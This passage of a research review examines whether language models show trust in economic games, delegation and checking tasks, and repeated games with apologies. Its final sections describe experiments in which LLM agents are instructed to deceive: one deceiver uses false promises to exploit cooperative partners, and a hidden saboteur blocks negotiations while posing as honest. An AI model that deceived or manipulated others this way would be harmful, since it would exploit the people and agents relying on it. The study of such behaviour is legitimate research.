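The results on risk are more informative. As the trustee became more likely to cooperate, more of GPT-4's personas relied on the trustee. The increase was close to that in people, while Vicuna-13b showed no similar increase. GPT-4 therefore took the odds into account, but a sensible player would also do that in a gamble that involved no trust. Xie and colleagues used Bohnet and Zeckhauser's games to test how models respond to risk, and did not examine whether GPT-4 requires better odds when the outcome depends on a person than when it depends on chance.

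The best evidence that GPT-4 behaves like people comes from comparing how often each relies on a person with how often each takes a gamble that has the same 46 per cent chance of winning. When offered the chance to rely on a person, 72 per cent of GPT-4's personas did so, compared with 54 per cent of people. When offered the gamble, 21 per cent of the personas took it, compared with 29 per cent of people. GPT-4 therefore had the same preference as people, but the gap between its two rates was 51 percentage points, about twice the 25-point gap for people.

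This human preference seems to contradict betrayal aversion, since people here took a risk on a person more readily than on chance. The experiments' different procedures may explain this. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trustors named the minimum probability they would accept without knowing the actual one. In the other experiment, trustors knew the odds and decided whether to rely on someone, which may have made them feel they ought to trust, as Dunning and colleagues describe. A model could therefore resemble people in one of these experiments and differ from them in the other.

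GPT-4's preference could also come from generosity rather than trust. If the other player gains from being trusted, as in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, a generous player has an extra reason to choose the person. The dictator game can test this explanation because it measures generosity alone. Post-training may also have made the model avoid anything described as gambling.

### How much of the transfer depends on a return

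Xie and colleagues compared GPT-4's average transfers with those in Cox's 2004 article. The last column divides the difference between the two games by the transfer in the trust game:

| | Trust game | Dictator game | Difference | Share that depends on a possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $6.0 | $3.6 | $2.4 | 40% |
| GPT-4 | $6.9 | $6.3 | $0.6 | 9% |

Xie and colleagues count this as a similarity, because both people and GPT-4 sent significantly more when the trustee could return something. But the sizes of the increases suggest otherwise. GPT-4 sent $6.90 in the trust game, more than people did, and nearly as much when the trustee could return nothing. By Cox's reasoning, only the difference of about 60 cents is evidence of trust.

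The trustee's stated gender changed GPT-4's transfer more than telling it that the trustee could not return any money. Compared with its original transfer, GPT-4 sent $0.55 more when the prompt described the trustee as a woman and $0.21 less when it described the trustee as a man, a difference of $0.76.

GPT-4's written reasoning suggests it noticed that the dictator could get nothing back. In the trust game, one persona wrote of "putting faith in people", while in the dictator game another wrote about fairness and kindness. Yet GPT-4 sent almost the same amount in both games, which is a good reason not to treat a model's stated reasons as evidence of what determined its choice.

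This comparison is imprecise. The 95 per cent range for the difference, calculated from the reported p-values, is roughly $0.40 to $4.40 in people and −$0.10 to $1.30 in GPT-4. The share that depends on a return could therefore be anywhere from 7 to 73 per cent in people, and is at most about 19 per cent in GPT-4. GPT-4's share is probably smaller than people's, but these data don't prove it.

The repeated game adds little evidence that GPT-4 plays as people do. Xie and colleagues examined games between 16 pairs of GPT-4 personas for three patterns found in human play: trustees usually return more than the trustor sent, the share they return is stable, and transfers don't fluctuate much. The patterns appeared in 87.5, 87.5 and 100 per cent of GPT-4's games, respectively, compared with 62.5, 56.25 and 43.75 per cent of GPT-3.5's. However, a trustor that sent $5 in every round and a trustee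 that always returned $7 would show all three patterns, even if neither responded to the other.

### Personas and responses to a partner

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respond to their partners. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they entered the games by hand into the public chatbots ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (now Gemini). Each player started with 12 points, and the trustor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12. Some games had one round and others had up to six. In one version, rolling a six on a die ended the game early. They compared the chatbots with 82 women from an earlier experiment.

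Without a persona, all three models sent about half of their points in the single-round game, as people did. As trustees, the models returned 23 to 32 per cent of what they could, more than the 17 per cent people returned. People's answers varied about twice as much as any one model's repeated answers.

Ou and colleagues then told the models to play as selfish or unselfish people. This changed the amounts sent and returned by 2 to 2.5 times as much as switching from one model to another did. For comparison, they divided the human players by how much they had given away in a dictator game. Selfish people had given less than 5 units out of 50, and unselfish people at least 15. The table shows the share of points that trustors sent in the single-round trust game:

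| Trustor | Selfish | Unselfish |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 49% | about 66% |
| Bard | 49% | 66% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 23% | 73% |
| Claude | 20% | 87% |

Selfish people still sent about half of their points. They had given almost nothing in the dictator game, so generosity can hardly explain their transfers, and they presumably hoped to get something back. ChatGPT-4 and Claude sent much less when told to be selfish, which suggests that their transfers depended more on generosity than people's did. This fits the small difference between GPT-4's transfers in Xie and colleagues' two games. But Bard matched people almost exactly. Being told to be selfish also differs from having a selfish character, so people given that instruction might send less than half too.

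The results also show why it is hard to determine a model's propensity to trust. Without a persona, ChatGPT-4 sent about half of its points. When GPT-4 played Xie and colleagues' 53 characters, none of whom had instructions to be especially trusting, it sent a median of 70 per cent of its money.

People and models differed most in how they responded to a partner. When a trustee returned 10 percentage points more, human trustors, selfish and unselfish alike, sent about 14 points more in the next round. ChatGPT-4 and Bard hardly changed what they sent, and Claude sent about 2 points less. Some models responded more in the version with the die or with a persona, but the pattern was not stable. In the 1995 framework, the outcome of one risk changes the trustor's view of the trustee and so affects the next decision, but Ou and colleagues found little sign of this in the models.

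But their procedure may have hidden it. They had each chatbot play both sides, five games at a time, so it had no independent partner whose moves could surprise it. The chatbot may have been composing a plausible record of a game instead of playing one. A fairer test would give each player a separate conversation and tell it only what the other player did.

### What newer models do

The models in these three studies are long out of date. More recent experiments have mostly examined other aspects of the game, and none of those described below was designed to repeat Cox's subtraction. But they suggest that the 2023 models' generosity was not typical of all models.

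Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, used a donation game in which a player can give up some of its own payoff to give another player a larger benefit, and the two never meet again. When players can't learn about each other's reputations, a self-interested player has no reason to give. Under these conditions, GPT-4o mini still gave in 36 per cent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 8 per cent, while DeepSeek-V3.1's chat version and Llama 4 Maverick never gave. Zhu and colleagues also found that models trained to reason at length followed incentives more closely, giving only when a good reputation would benefit them later. The researchers prompted every model to pursue its own interest, so the results are not directly comparable with those for Xie and colleagues' personas.

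*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning et al., 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with 78,657 people across ten roles in economic games, including the trustor's. Without a persona, the model usually repeated the same one or two choices, while people's choices varied widely. Jackson and colleagues then gave the model profiles such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5" and looked for the mixture of profiles that best reproduced the spread of human choices. For the trustor's role, profiles that specified only risk aversion reproduced this spread better than profiles that specified only trust.

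This result supports the view that transfers depend heavily on people's attitude to risk, although the result also depends on how GPT-4.1 interprets the word "trust". Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit does not establish what motivates people. Character traits in the prompt still affect what 2026 models do with their money, and in similar ways. The relationships between traits and choices in Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 correlated at 0.83 to 0.88 with those in GPT-4.1.

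#### What models expect trustees to return

Yan and colleagues measured a model's expectation of trustees without asking it to send anything. They showed the model the results of five games in which trustors sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, and asked what share the next trustee would return. They then used software to simulate five new games in which trustees returned money at the predicted rate, and showed the model those results in a new prompt. After up to 30 repetitions, the starting figures had almost no influence, and the predictions reflected what the model expects of trustees in general, which statisticians call a prior.

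The method works because each prediction is a compromise between the evidence and the prior. In Yan and colleagues' Bayesian account, the new prediction is

(a + money returned) ÷ (a + b + money available)

Here a ÷ (a + b) is the share the model predicts beforehand, and a + b is the weight given to that prediction. Suppose a is 3.7 and b is 6.3, so the model predicts 37 per cent. The five transfers total $25, which is tripled to $75. If the first five trustees return $60, or 80 per cent, the model's next prediction is 63.7 ÷ 85, or about 75 per cent. The next five trustees return roughly that share, and the prediction falls a little further. Each repetition removes about 12 per cent of the remaining distance to 37 per cent, so after 30 repetitions the average prediction is about 38 per cent.

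Yan and colleagues tested 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. GPT-4.1's expectations were closest to what human trustees return. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected less than human trustees return, so newer models are not necessarily closer to people. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions formed two clusters, which an average would not show.

These expectations could help explain how much models send. A trustor who cares only about money should send some only if it expects to get back more than a third of the tripled amount. If a model expected 25 per cent and still sent $7, it would have to be generous, fond of risk or ignoring its own forecast. Yan and colleagues had models predict returns and play as trustees, but not as trustors, so we don't know whether the models' transfers follow their expectations. Researchers could find out by showing a model records of generous or stingy trustees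 and then asking it to send money in both the trust game and the dictator game. If expectations matter, the records should affect only its transfers in the trust game.

#### Longer memories

Models respond to what has happened in a game, at least in some experiments. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had seven openly available models play four games, including the trust game, against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. They varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. With no history, the models hardly cooperated in the trust game, unlike the 2023 chatbots that sent half their points to a stranger. This may be because the researchers prompted the players to maximize their long-term rewards.

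Most models cooperated much more once they could see two past rounds. As the visible history grew longer, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95 per cent or more in the other ten. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51.2 per cent of the time when it could see two past rounds and 9.5 per cent when it could see 80, and its reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19.

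Liu and colleagues tested several possible causes of the decline in cooperation. When they replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation, while keeping the prompt the same length, cooperation largely recovered, so the decline came from the history's content rather than its length. Cooperation often declined less in models that answered without reasoning step by step.

In another test, they trained Mistral-7B on reasoning about long-term consequences from a different game. The model then cooperated almost all the time in the trust game, even with 80 rounds of history. But 98 per cent of the selected reasoning had ended in cooperation, so the training may partly have taught the model to cooperate regardless of its reasons. The effect carried over to games with different rules and labels, which weakens this concern somewhat.

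A human trustor would also lose trust in a partner who kept betraying them. The question for the 1995 framework is whether the models form a view of the partner or just continue the pattern in the text. Liu and colleagues suspect that they continue the pattern, since one early betrayal can lead to retaliation, which fills the record with betrayals and makes further ones more likely. Researchers could test this by adding a note that a payment error, not the trustee, caused the first missing return. A trustor that judges its partner should forgive the loss, while one that continues the pattern should retaliate as before.

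### What an anonymous partner leaves out

The trust game was not designed to test the organizational framework. Berg and colleagues deliberately kept the trustee anonymous, so the trustor had no information about that person's benevolence or integrity. Ability hardly matters, because returning money takes no skill. Of the framework's four causes of trust, only propensity to trust remains, and it had the smallest weight in Colquitt and colleagues' meta-analysis. Even in people, behaviour in the game is weakly related to trust elsewhere. In *Measuring Trust*, the amount sent correlated at only 0.22 with an index of past trusting behaviour.

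A single-round game therefore cannot show whether a model weighs the three qualities as the framework predicts. It could at most show how readily the model relies on a stranger, and only after researchers subtract what it would give out of generosity. Because this readiness varies so much with the persona, any such result describes a model together with a prompt.

Yan and colleagues added descriptions of the trustor to the game, but not of the trustee. GPT-4.1 predicted that trustees would return 18 per cent to a trustor who was neither warm nor competent. Competence alone raised this by about 2 percentage points and warmth alone by 16. For a trustor with both qualities, the prediction was 45 per cent. These predictions are about how well people repay a trustor, so they don't show that GPT-4.1 trusts warm people more than competent ones. Trustees have little reason to repay a trustor for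 being good at their job.

Repeated games provide ambiguous evidence about the trustee's motives. A trustee who returns half of the money each time might be kind, might be following a principle of fairness, or might just want the trustor to keep sending money. The last round helps identify the third motive, because a purely strategic trustee has no reason to return anything then. It does not distinguish kindness from principle, which are different causes of trust in the framework.

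To test the framework, researchers would have to describe the trustee and use the same descriptions in a dictator game, where the recipient can't return anything. Suppose a model sends $8 to an honest trustee and $5 to a dishonest one in the trust game, but gives them $6.50 and $5 in the dictator game. Half of the $3 difference in the trust game is then just greater generosity towards honest people. Only the other $1.50 depends on what the trustee might return, so the full $3 shouldn't be counted as an effect of integrity on trust.

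Testing the effect of ability requires a further change to the game, because the trustee must have something to be good at. The experimenter could let the trustee invest the transfer instead of tripling it automatically, so that a skilled trustee turns $5 into $15 and an unskilled one loses most of it. Describing the trustee as a skilled investor should then raise the transfer, but it should make little difference in the ordinary game, where the experimenter does the tripling. A model that sent more to the skilled investor in both versions would be responding to the favourable description, whether or not the skill could affect its return.

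## Trust measured by whether a model checks its partner's work

A colleague produces work, and a trustor can check each piece or use it as it is, whereas the partner in the trust game is a stranger with no task to perform. A trustor who checks less at the same stakes shows evidence of behavioural trust, and researchers can track the amount of checking from one task to the next.

### How failures of skill and honesty should differ

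In the 1995 framework, outcomes change the three perceived qualities, so the effect of a failure depends on which quality seems to be lacking. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains why a failure of competence should damage trust less than a failure of honesty. People believe that a skilled person can do well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, while an unskilled person can only do badly, so they treat one poor performance as weak evidence of incompetence. They also believe that anyone may behave honestly when it benefits them or when someone is watching, but that only a dishonest person steals. One theft is then strong evidence of dishonesty, and later good conduct does little to outweigh it.

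This should also affect how well an apology works, because an apology admits guilt and promises improvement. Kim and colleagues expected the promise to matter more after a mistake, and the admission to matter more after a dishonest act. They asked 200 business students to act as a manager hiring a tax accountant. The students watched an interview in which a recruiter told the applicant she had been accused at her last job of filing a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version she had not known the tax rules, and in the other she had done it on purpose. She then either apologized and promised it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

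An apology generally worked better after the accusation of ignorance, and a denial worked better after the accusation of dishonesty. This pattern appeared in the students' ratings of the applicant's integrity, their willingness to hire her and the responsibilities they would give her. It did not appear in their ratings of her competence, or on a scale of willingness to take risks that Kim and colleagues adapted from Mayer and Davis. Of their measures, that scale is the closest to the 1995 framework's definition of trust, so the results only partly support the framework. In a pilot study with 71 other students, each accusation lowered ratings of both competence and integrity, perhaps because the video stopped before the applicant could answer.

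The framework predicts that a language model will check its partner's work less as the partner builds up a good record, and more after a failure. It also predicts that a lie will increase checking more than a mistake will.

### A game in which checking costs a coin

Chen tests the part of this prediction that concerns a partner's record. Four agents, A to D, each know the answer to one arithmetic puzzle and need all four answers to form the password that lets them escape. A, B and C are copies of the model under test. D is a script, so Chen decides when its answer is wrong. Each agent can see who has endorsed an answer for the other three puzzles, but not the answer itself.

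In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it, or submit a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates one agent at random. An agent scores its remaining coins if it escapes and nothing if it dies.

Nobody tells the agents when D is wrong, but they can find out by checking D's puzzle and getting a different answer. A failed password also shows that something was wrong, but not which part.

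Some models check a lot whatever their partners do, so Chen compares each model with a memoryless copy, which reasons normally within a game but carries nothing over from earlier games. The ordinary version keeps a running summary from game to game, so it can learn that its partners are reliable. The table shows the average number of checks per game. The last column covers only the games after D's single mistake.

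| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Change | Memory, D wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

Four of the six models cut their checking by about 60 to 85 per cent when everyone was reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is unclear, because Chen reports its drop as statistically significant in the main text but not in the appendix. The samples are small: five runs for each model with a reliable D, ten for each pattern of failures, and at least 50 separate games for each memoryless copy. The large drops in the four stronger models are still clear, but comparisons between models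 are much less certain.

It is less clear whom the models had come to trust. Chen describes the drop as a discount for a proven partner, meaning D, but the figures include checks on all the agents. The memoryless GPT-5.1 aimed only 7 per cent of its checks at D, or about 0.2 per game, so nearly all of its drop of 2.4 checks must come from checking other copies of itself less often. The same is true of Gemini 3.1 Pro. There is better evidence that the two Claude models came to trust D in particular. Multiplying total checks by D's share gives a fall from about 1.2 checks of D per game to 0.2 for Opus, and from about 1.3 to 0.5 for Sonnet.

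Shorter games could also explain part of the drop. Memoryless agents check the puzzles in order and reach D's, the fourth, only in the second or third round, so if one agent submits the password in the first round, nobody checks D's puzzle. One Opus agent justified its choice by citing "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern", which suggests that it had learned how these games usually go as well as how good each partner was.

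### What changes after a mistake

Chen reports that models differ in whose work they check after D's single mistake. In the later games, 48 per cent of GPT-5.1's checks were of D's work, compared with 7 per cent for the memoryless copy. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 28 and 3 per cent. For Opus and Sonnet, D's share stayed at about a quarter, which Chen interprets as re-checking the whole team.

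But a memoryless agent has no record of D at all, good or bad. To see what the mistake itself did, we can compare agents that remember it with agents that remember a D who was always right. The table gives rough counts of checks per game, again from multiplying each model's total by D's share:

| Model | Checks of D: always right → wrong once | Checks of the others: always right → wrong once |
|---|---|---|
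| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.16 → 0.52 | 1.17 → 1.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 → 0.54 | 1.67 → 1.65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.06 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00 → 0.76 | 0.63 → 2.00 |

On this comparison, GPT-5.1 still makes most of its extra checks on D. Gemini 3.1 Pro makes about two-thirds of its extra checks on agents that had done nothing wrong, a larger proportion than Opus does. Sonnet's checking doesn't change at all after one early mistake, so it doesn't re-check the whole team. With five runs on one side and ten on the other, some of these differences may be due to chance, as may the division Chen draws.

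Sonnet did react when D was right for three games and then wrong for two. Its checks rose to 2.87 per game, and Opus's rose to 2.51. This is the best evidence in the experiment that models withdraw trust after giving it, because a mistake in the first game comes before the model has any trust to withdraw.

Chen's most surprising result is about the timing of mistakes, with detailed figures for only the two Claude models. Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its later checks at D when D was wrong in games 1 and 2, but only 24 per cent when D was wrong in games 1 and 5, even though one of those mistakes was more recent. For Opus, the figures were 53 and 37 per cent. Each model made almost the same total number of checks in both cases, so the timing affected whom it checked rather than how much it checked.

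Part of this difference comes from the averaging. With mistakes in games 1 and 5, three of the nine games in the average come before the second mistake. If agents behaved in those three games as they did after a single mistake, and were as suspicious in the other six as after two adjacent mistakes, the averages would be about 46 per cent for Sonnet and 43 per cent for Opus. This accounts for roughly a third of the gap in Sonnet and more than half of it in Opus.

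Chen suggests that two adjacent mistakes fit a simple story in the agents' running summaries, that D is unreliable, while two scattered mistakes do not. Alternatively, the agents may have had less evidence against D when the mistakes were far apart. By game 5 they may have been checking less, which would make them more likely to discover the second mistake through a failed password, and a failed password does not reveal whose answer was wrong. Chen held constant how often D failed, but not how much the agents knew about it.

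Constant checking was a poor strategy in this game. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash survived 44 per cent of the time when D sometimes failed, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.1. Of the Gemini agents' deaths, 99 per cent came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password. The same caution might have been sensible under rules that made passing safe and a coin worth less. Chen's measure shows whether a model checks less than before, but not whether it checks the right amount.

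### When a check is worth its price

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, calculate the right amount. They wrote 324 scenarios covering 23 kinds of collaboration, such as resolving conflicting advice and deciding when to take over a task. A model makes three decisions in each scenario, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner or pay for a backup. The prompt states how likely each kind of partner is to succeed and what everything costs, so the best action at each step has an exact answer. It is the action with the lowest expected total cost:

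expected total cost = expected cost now + average of the lowest expected costs afterwards

The average includes every result the action might reveal, weighted by its probability. An action can therefore be worthwhile because of what the model learns from it.

In one scenario, a partner has three jobs to complete, the first and third of type X and the second of type Y. The partner has a 70 per cent chance of being good at each type. It succeeds 90 per cent of the time at a type it is good at and 30 per cent of the time at one it is weak at. The model can delegate a job for free, or buy a backup that guarantees the job gets done but gives no information about the partner. A failure costs 4, 8 or 12, depending on the job, and the backups cost 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. After the first job, a software update has a 40 per cent chance of resetting the partner's skill at X, which leaves it equally likely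 to be good or weak at that type.

The partner's chance of success on the first job is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, so delegating it has an expected cost of 4 × 0.28 = 1.12, which is already less than the cost of the backup. The result also helps the model decide whether to delegate the last job. After a success, the chance that the partner is good at X rises from 70 to 87.5 per cent, and the update then lowers it to 72.5 per cent. Delegating the last job would then have an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, compared with 3.5 for the backup, so the model should delegate again. After a failure, delegating the last job would have an expected cost of 5.88, so the model should use the backup. Over all three jobs, the expected cost is 6.63 if the model delegates the first job and 7.54 if it starts with a backup.

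The result of the Y job should not affect the last decision, because skill at Y is not evidence of skill at X. This is consistent with the 1995 framework, which treats ability as specific to a domain.

Another scenario shows why a test can be informative and still not worth buying. A team working with an archive can pay 0.30 to test a junior colleague who supplies counterexamples. Without the test, the expected total cost is 10.009. The test lowers later costs by 0.046 on average, so the total becomes

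10.009 − 0.046 + 0.30 = 10.262, allowing for rounding

and the team is about 0.25 worse off. The benefit is so small because a test saves money only if its result changes a later decision. It would come to 0.046 if, for example, one test in ten changed the plan and each change saved 0.46. Six of the seven models bought the test, and only GPT-5.6 Sol declined it.

The table summarizes the main results. The figures for unneeded and skipped tests come from 74 scenarios that begin with a choice of whether to test a partner. The last column comes from 15 other scenarios, where the best first action has a slightly lower immediate payoff but lets the model learn something useful about a partner.

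| Model | All three decisions optimal | Unneeded tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) | Informative first action (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 0 |
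| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 3 |

DeepSeek and Qwen scored lower partly because some of their answers were unreadable, which ended the scenario and counted as an error. Each model went through each scenario only once, so the results don't show how much its choices vary.

Most models checked too much. Of the 108 unneeded tests they bought, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have lowered later costs. Yet the same models often passed up information they could have gained from ordinary work. In one scenario, a model can reserve the shipping routes of two advisers or follow the advice of one. Reserving both is slightly cheaper at first (1.837 against 1.860), but shows only whether at least one route worked. Following one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which lowers the total expected cost from 9.28 to 8.68. Sonnet 5 took the cheaper first step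 in 14 of 15 such scenarios. Seven of the 15 have a counterpart in which the model can buy similar information as an explicit audit, and Sonnet bought it in all seven.

### Trust as an estimate joined to costs

Chu and Huang's formula has no term for trust and uses only the chance of each outcome and the costs. This suggests an alternative to the 1995 framework. A model that seems to trust a partner may only have estimated how reliable the partner is and weighed that estimate against the cost of checking.

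Much of the evidence fits this expected-cost account. Chen's agents check less as a partner's good record grows, which is what anyone estimating reliability would do, and Chen accepts that Bayesian updating may be part of the explanation. Models also estimate reliability quite well. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models used a record of past interactions to pick the most reliable of four peers more than 90 per cent of the time on questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. On a much harder set of science questions, two small Qwen models did so 40 to 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol's decisions almost exactly match those of an ideal agent calculating expected costs.

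The other six models fit less well. An agent that weighed costs correctly would never pay for a test that cannot change its decisions, or buy information as an audit while passing up similar information from ordinary work. The models' mistakes did not come only from poor estimation. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang told the models the exact probabilities at each step. At steps where the earlier steps had gone the same way with and without these probabilities, Haiku 4.5 corrected six mistakes but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four and made three new ones.

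Several models also adjusted their reliance in the right direction after seeing evidence, but started from the wrong level. In one scenario, the cheapest choice is to keep a partner's ordinary contract after good work and switch to a more expensive performance contract after bad work. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract even after good work, and a still more protective one after bad work. A researcher who checked only whether reliance fell after a failure would miss this error.

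These departures do not support the 1995 framework, though. A useless test isn't worth its fee, whatever a model believes about its partner's ability, benevolence or integrity. The useless tests may not express distrust either. All but one of the 108 were of the contributor who was certain to stay, rather than the one who might be replaced. The models seem to have applied a sensible rule of thumb, that information about a permanent colleague stays useful longer, without comparing the benefit with the fee. Neither Chen nor Chu and Huang gave these tasks to people, so we don't know whether people would make the same mistakes.

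The expected-cost account can also make room for bad faith. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, show how with simple software agents rather than language models. Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate. The game sometimes flips a player's move by accident, so an agent has to infer what its partner meant to do. Let p be the chance, before the move, that the partner intended to cooperate, and e the chance of a flip. If the partner's move comes out as a defection, then

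chance that it was an accident = p × e ÷ (p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e))

If each move has a 10 per cent chance of being flipped, a defection by a partner who means to cooperate 95 per cent of the time has a 68 per cent chance of being an accident. For a partner who means to cooperate 80 per cent of the time, the chance is 31 per cent. The same act should therefore reduce trust much less when the partner has a good record, and an agent can work this out with no special attitude towards betrayal.

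Similar arithmetic reproduces the difference that Kim and colleagues describe. Suppose that 90 per cent of accountants are honest and 90 per cent are competent. Honest accountants falsify one return in 1,000, and dishonest ones falsify one in five. Competent accountants get one return in ten wrong, and incompetent ones get four in ten wrong. A single wrong return lowers the chance that an accountant is competent from 90 to 69 per cent, but a single falsified return lowers the chance that an accountant is honest from 90 to 4 per cent. A model that reacted more strongly to a lie than to a mistake might therefore only be estimating these probabilities well.

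The two theories make different predictions only when a dishonest partner and an incompetent one are equally likely to cause a loss of the same size. A trustor that considered only expected losses would check both partners equally often. People might not, since Bohnet and Zeckhauser's players demanded better odds when a person could betray them than when a random draw decided the outcome.

### Why a partner that only miscalculates is not enough

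Chen's D cannot help decide between the theories. It gives wrong answers to sums because a script makes it, it gains nothing from them, and it never breaks a promise. An agent that starts checking D again may have lowered its estimate of D's ability, or of its reliability in general, but has learned nothing about D's benevolence or integrity. Most of Chu and Huang's partners also differ only in ability. A few scenarios involve contracts that affect how hard a partner tries, or partners who may not disclose what they know. But the rules turn these motives into probabilities, so a model can find the best action without considering why a partner might fail.

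Small changes to Chen's game would make it a proper test. D would give the same wrong answers in the same games in two conditions, and the agents would then read a log of what had happened. In one log, D misread the puzzle. In the other, D solved it but submitted a wrong answer because D keeps the coins of any agent that dies. Both logs would include a statement that D will be wrong in one game out of ten from now on. This statement is needed because extra checks after the lie could otherwise reflect a sensible forecast that D will lie again. If the model still checked more after the lie, that would show that its reliance depends on something other than the chance of a loss. Only one of A, B and C should be the model under test. The other two should be separate scripts that are always right, so that their behaviour doesn't change too.

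Researchers have made similar comparisons with people trusting robots. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) examines whether a moral failure harms trust as much as a performance failure of the same size. In *I dont believe you* (2019), a robot breaks people's trust during a competitive game and then tries to repair it. *When Robots Say No* (2025), which reviews this work, reports that an apology can help when people attribute a robot's error to a lack of competence. In a navigation task, blaming outside causes restored the most trust, and attributing the failure to a lack of integrity restored the least. These results are roughly what Kim and colleagues' theory predicts. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison with a language model as the trustor.

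### Partners that may act in bad faith

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 played the prisoner's dilemma with a partner that defected once and otherwise cooperated. When told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in the third round. This suggests that the explanation for a failure can affect a model's response. But this explanation also gave GPT-4 reason to expect that its partner would usually cooperate in future, so an agent that only estimated reliability would forgive the defection too. GPT-4 is also very old now, so newer models may respond differently.

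Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, let partners give their own explanations. Copies of the small open model Gemma-3-12B played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and the game reversed each move 10 per cent of the time. Some agents were told to be benevolent, some to deceive, and some just to maximize their payoff. The payoff-maximizing agents returned to cooperation after 9 per cent of mutual defections when they could not send messages, and after 22 per cent when they could, because an agent could then say that it wanted to cooperate again.

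The agents instructed to deceive broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, and they and their partners mostly ended up defecting against each other. The partners may have stopped believing the promises, or they may have responded only to the moves. The deceivers defected far more often than the other agents, so even a partner that ignored every message would have defected against them.

In a second game, messages clearly helped a deceiver. Four players shared a resource that deteriorated unless enough of them gave up their own harvest to clean it. One deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 3.76 points per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while each partner's earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. A trustor that had come to doubt the deceiver's integrity should have given less weight to its promises. However, the benevolent agents could not stop cleaning for the deceiver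 without also harming each other, and they had instructions not to take advantage of anyone, so their losses are only weak evidence that they still believed the deceiver.

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied apologies in more capable models. They told two copies of the same model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone, let each decide whether to apologize, showed both the result, and asked for their next moves. After exploiting their partners, copies of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologized, and then cooperated in 96 and 99 per cent of cases respectively. The exploited copies cooperated in only 66 and 46 per cent. They were thus much more cautious than their partners' next moves justified, although a player in this game has some reason to defect even against a partner it trusts.

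GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologized too consistently to show what happens without an apology, but Claude Opus 4.8 apologized less consistently. After being exploited, copies of Claude cooperated in 76 per cent of cases when the other copy apologized and 46 per cent when it did not. The apology may not have caused the difference, because in most of the games both copies also saw an invented earlier round. Claude apologized for exploiting its partner about 70 per cent of the time if both copies had apologized in that round, but 23 per cent if only the exploiting copy had. A friendly history could have encouraged one copy to apologize and the other to cooperate, so Ufeoshi and colleagues treat the link as an association. To test Kim and colleagues' theory, they would have to assign the apologies at random and state whether the defection was a mistake or deliberate.

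The negotiation experiment in Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues' *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) comes closest to separating bad faith from honest difficulty. Five parties negotiate over a series of projects, and a deal needs four of the five votes. One party secretly wants every negotiation to fail and hides this behind plausible objections. The others are honest, but some hold out for better terms. When a party rejects a reasonable offer, the rest cannot tell directly whether it is the saboteur or just demanding. After each negotiation, every agent gives the others a trust score between 0 and 1 and carries only these scores into the next negotiation.

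The agents' scores identified the saboteur within a few negotiations. This doesn't show that the agents recognized bad faith, because a saboteur may also block more deals and propose more that fail. One of the three scoring methods measures trust largely by how much a party obstructs agreement. To separate motive from behaviour, Sarker and colleagues would need to compare a saboteur with a hard bargainer who had the same record of votes and proposals, with both parties' reasons becoming known only afterwards.

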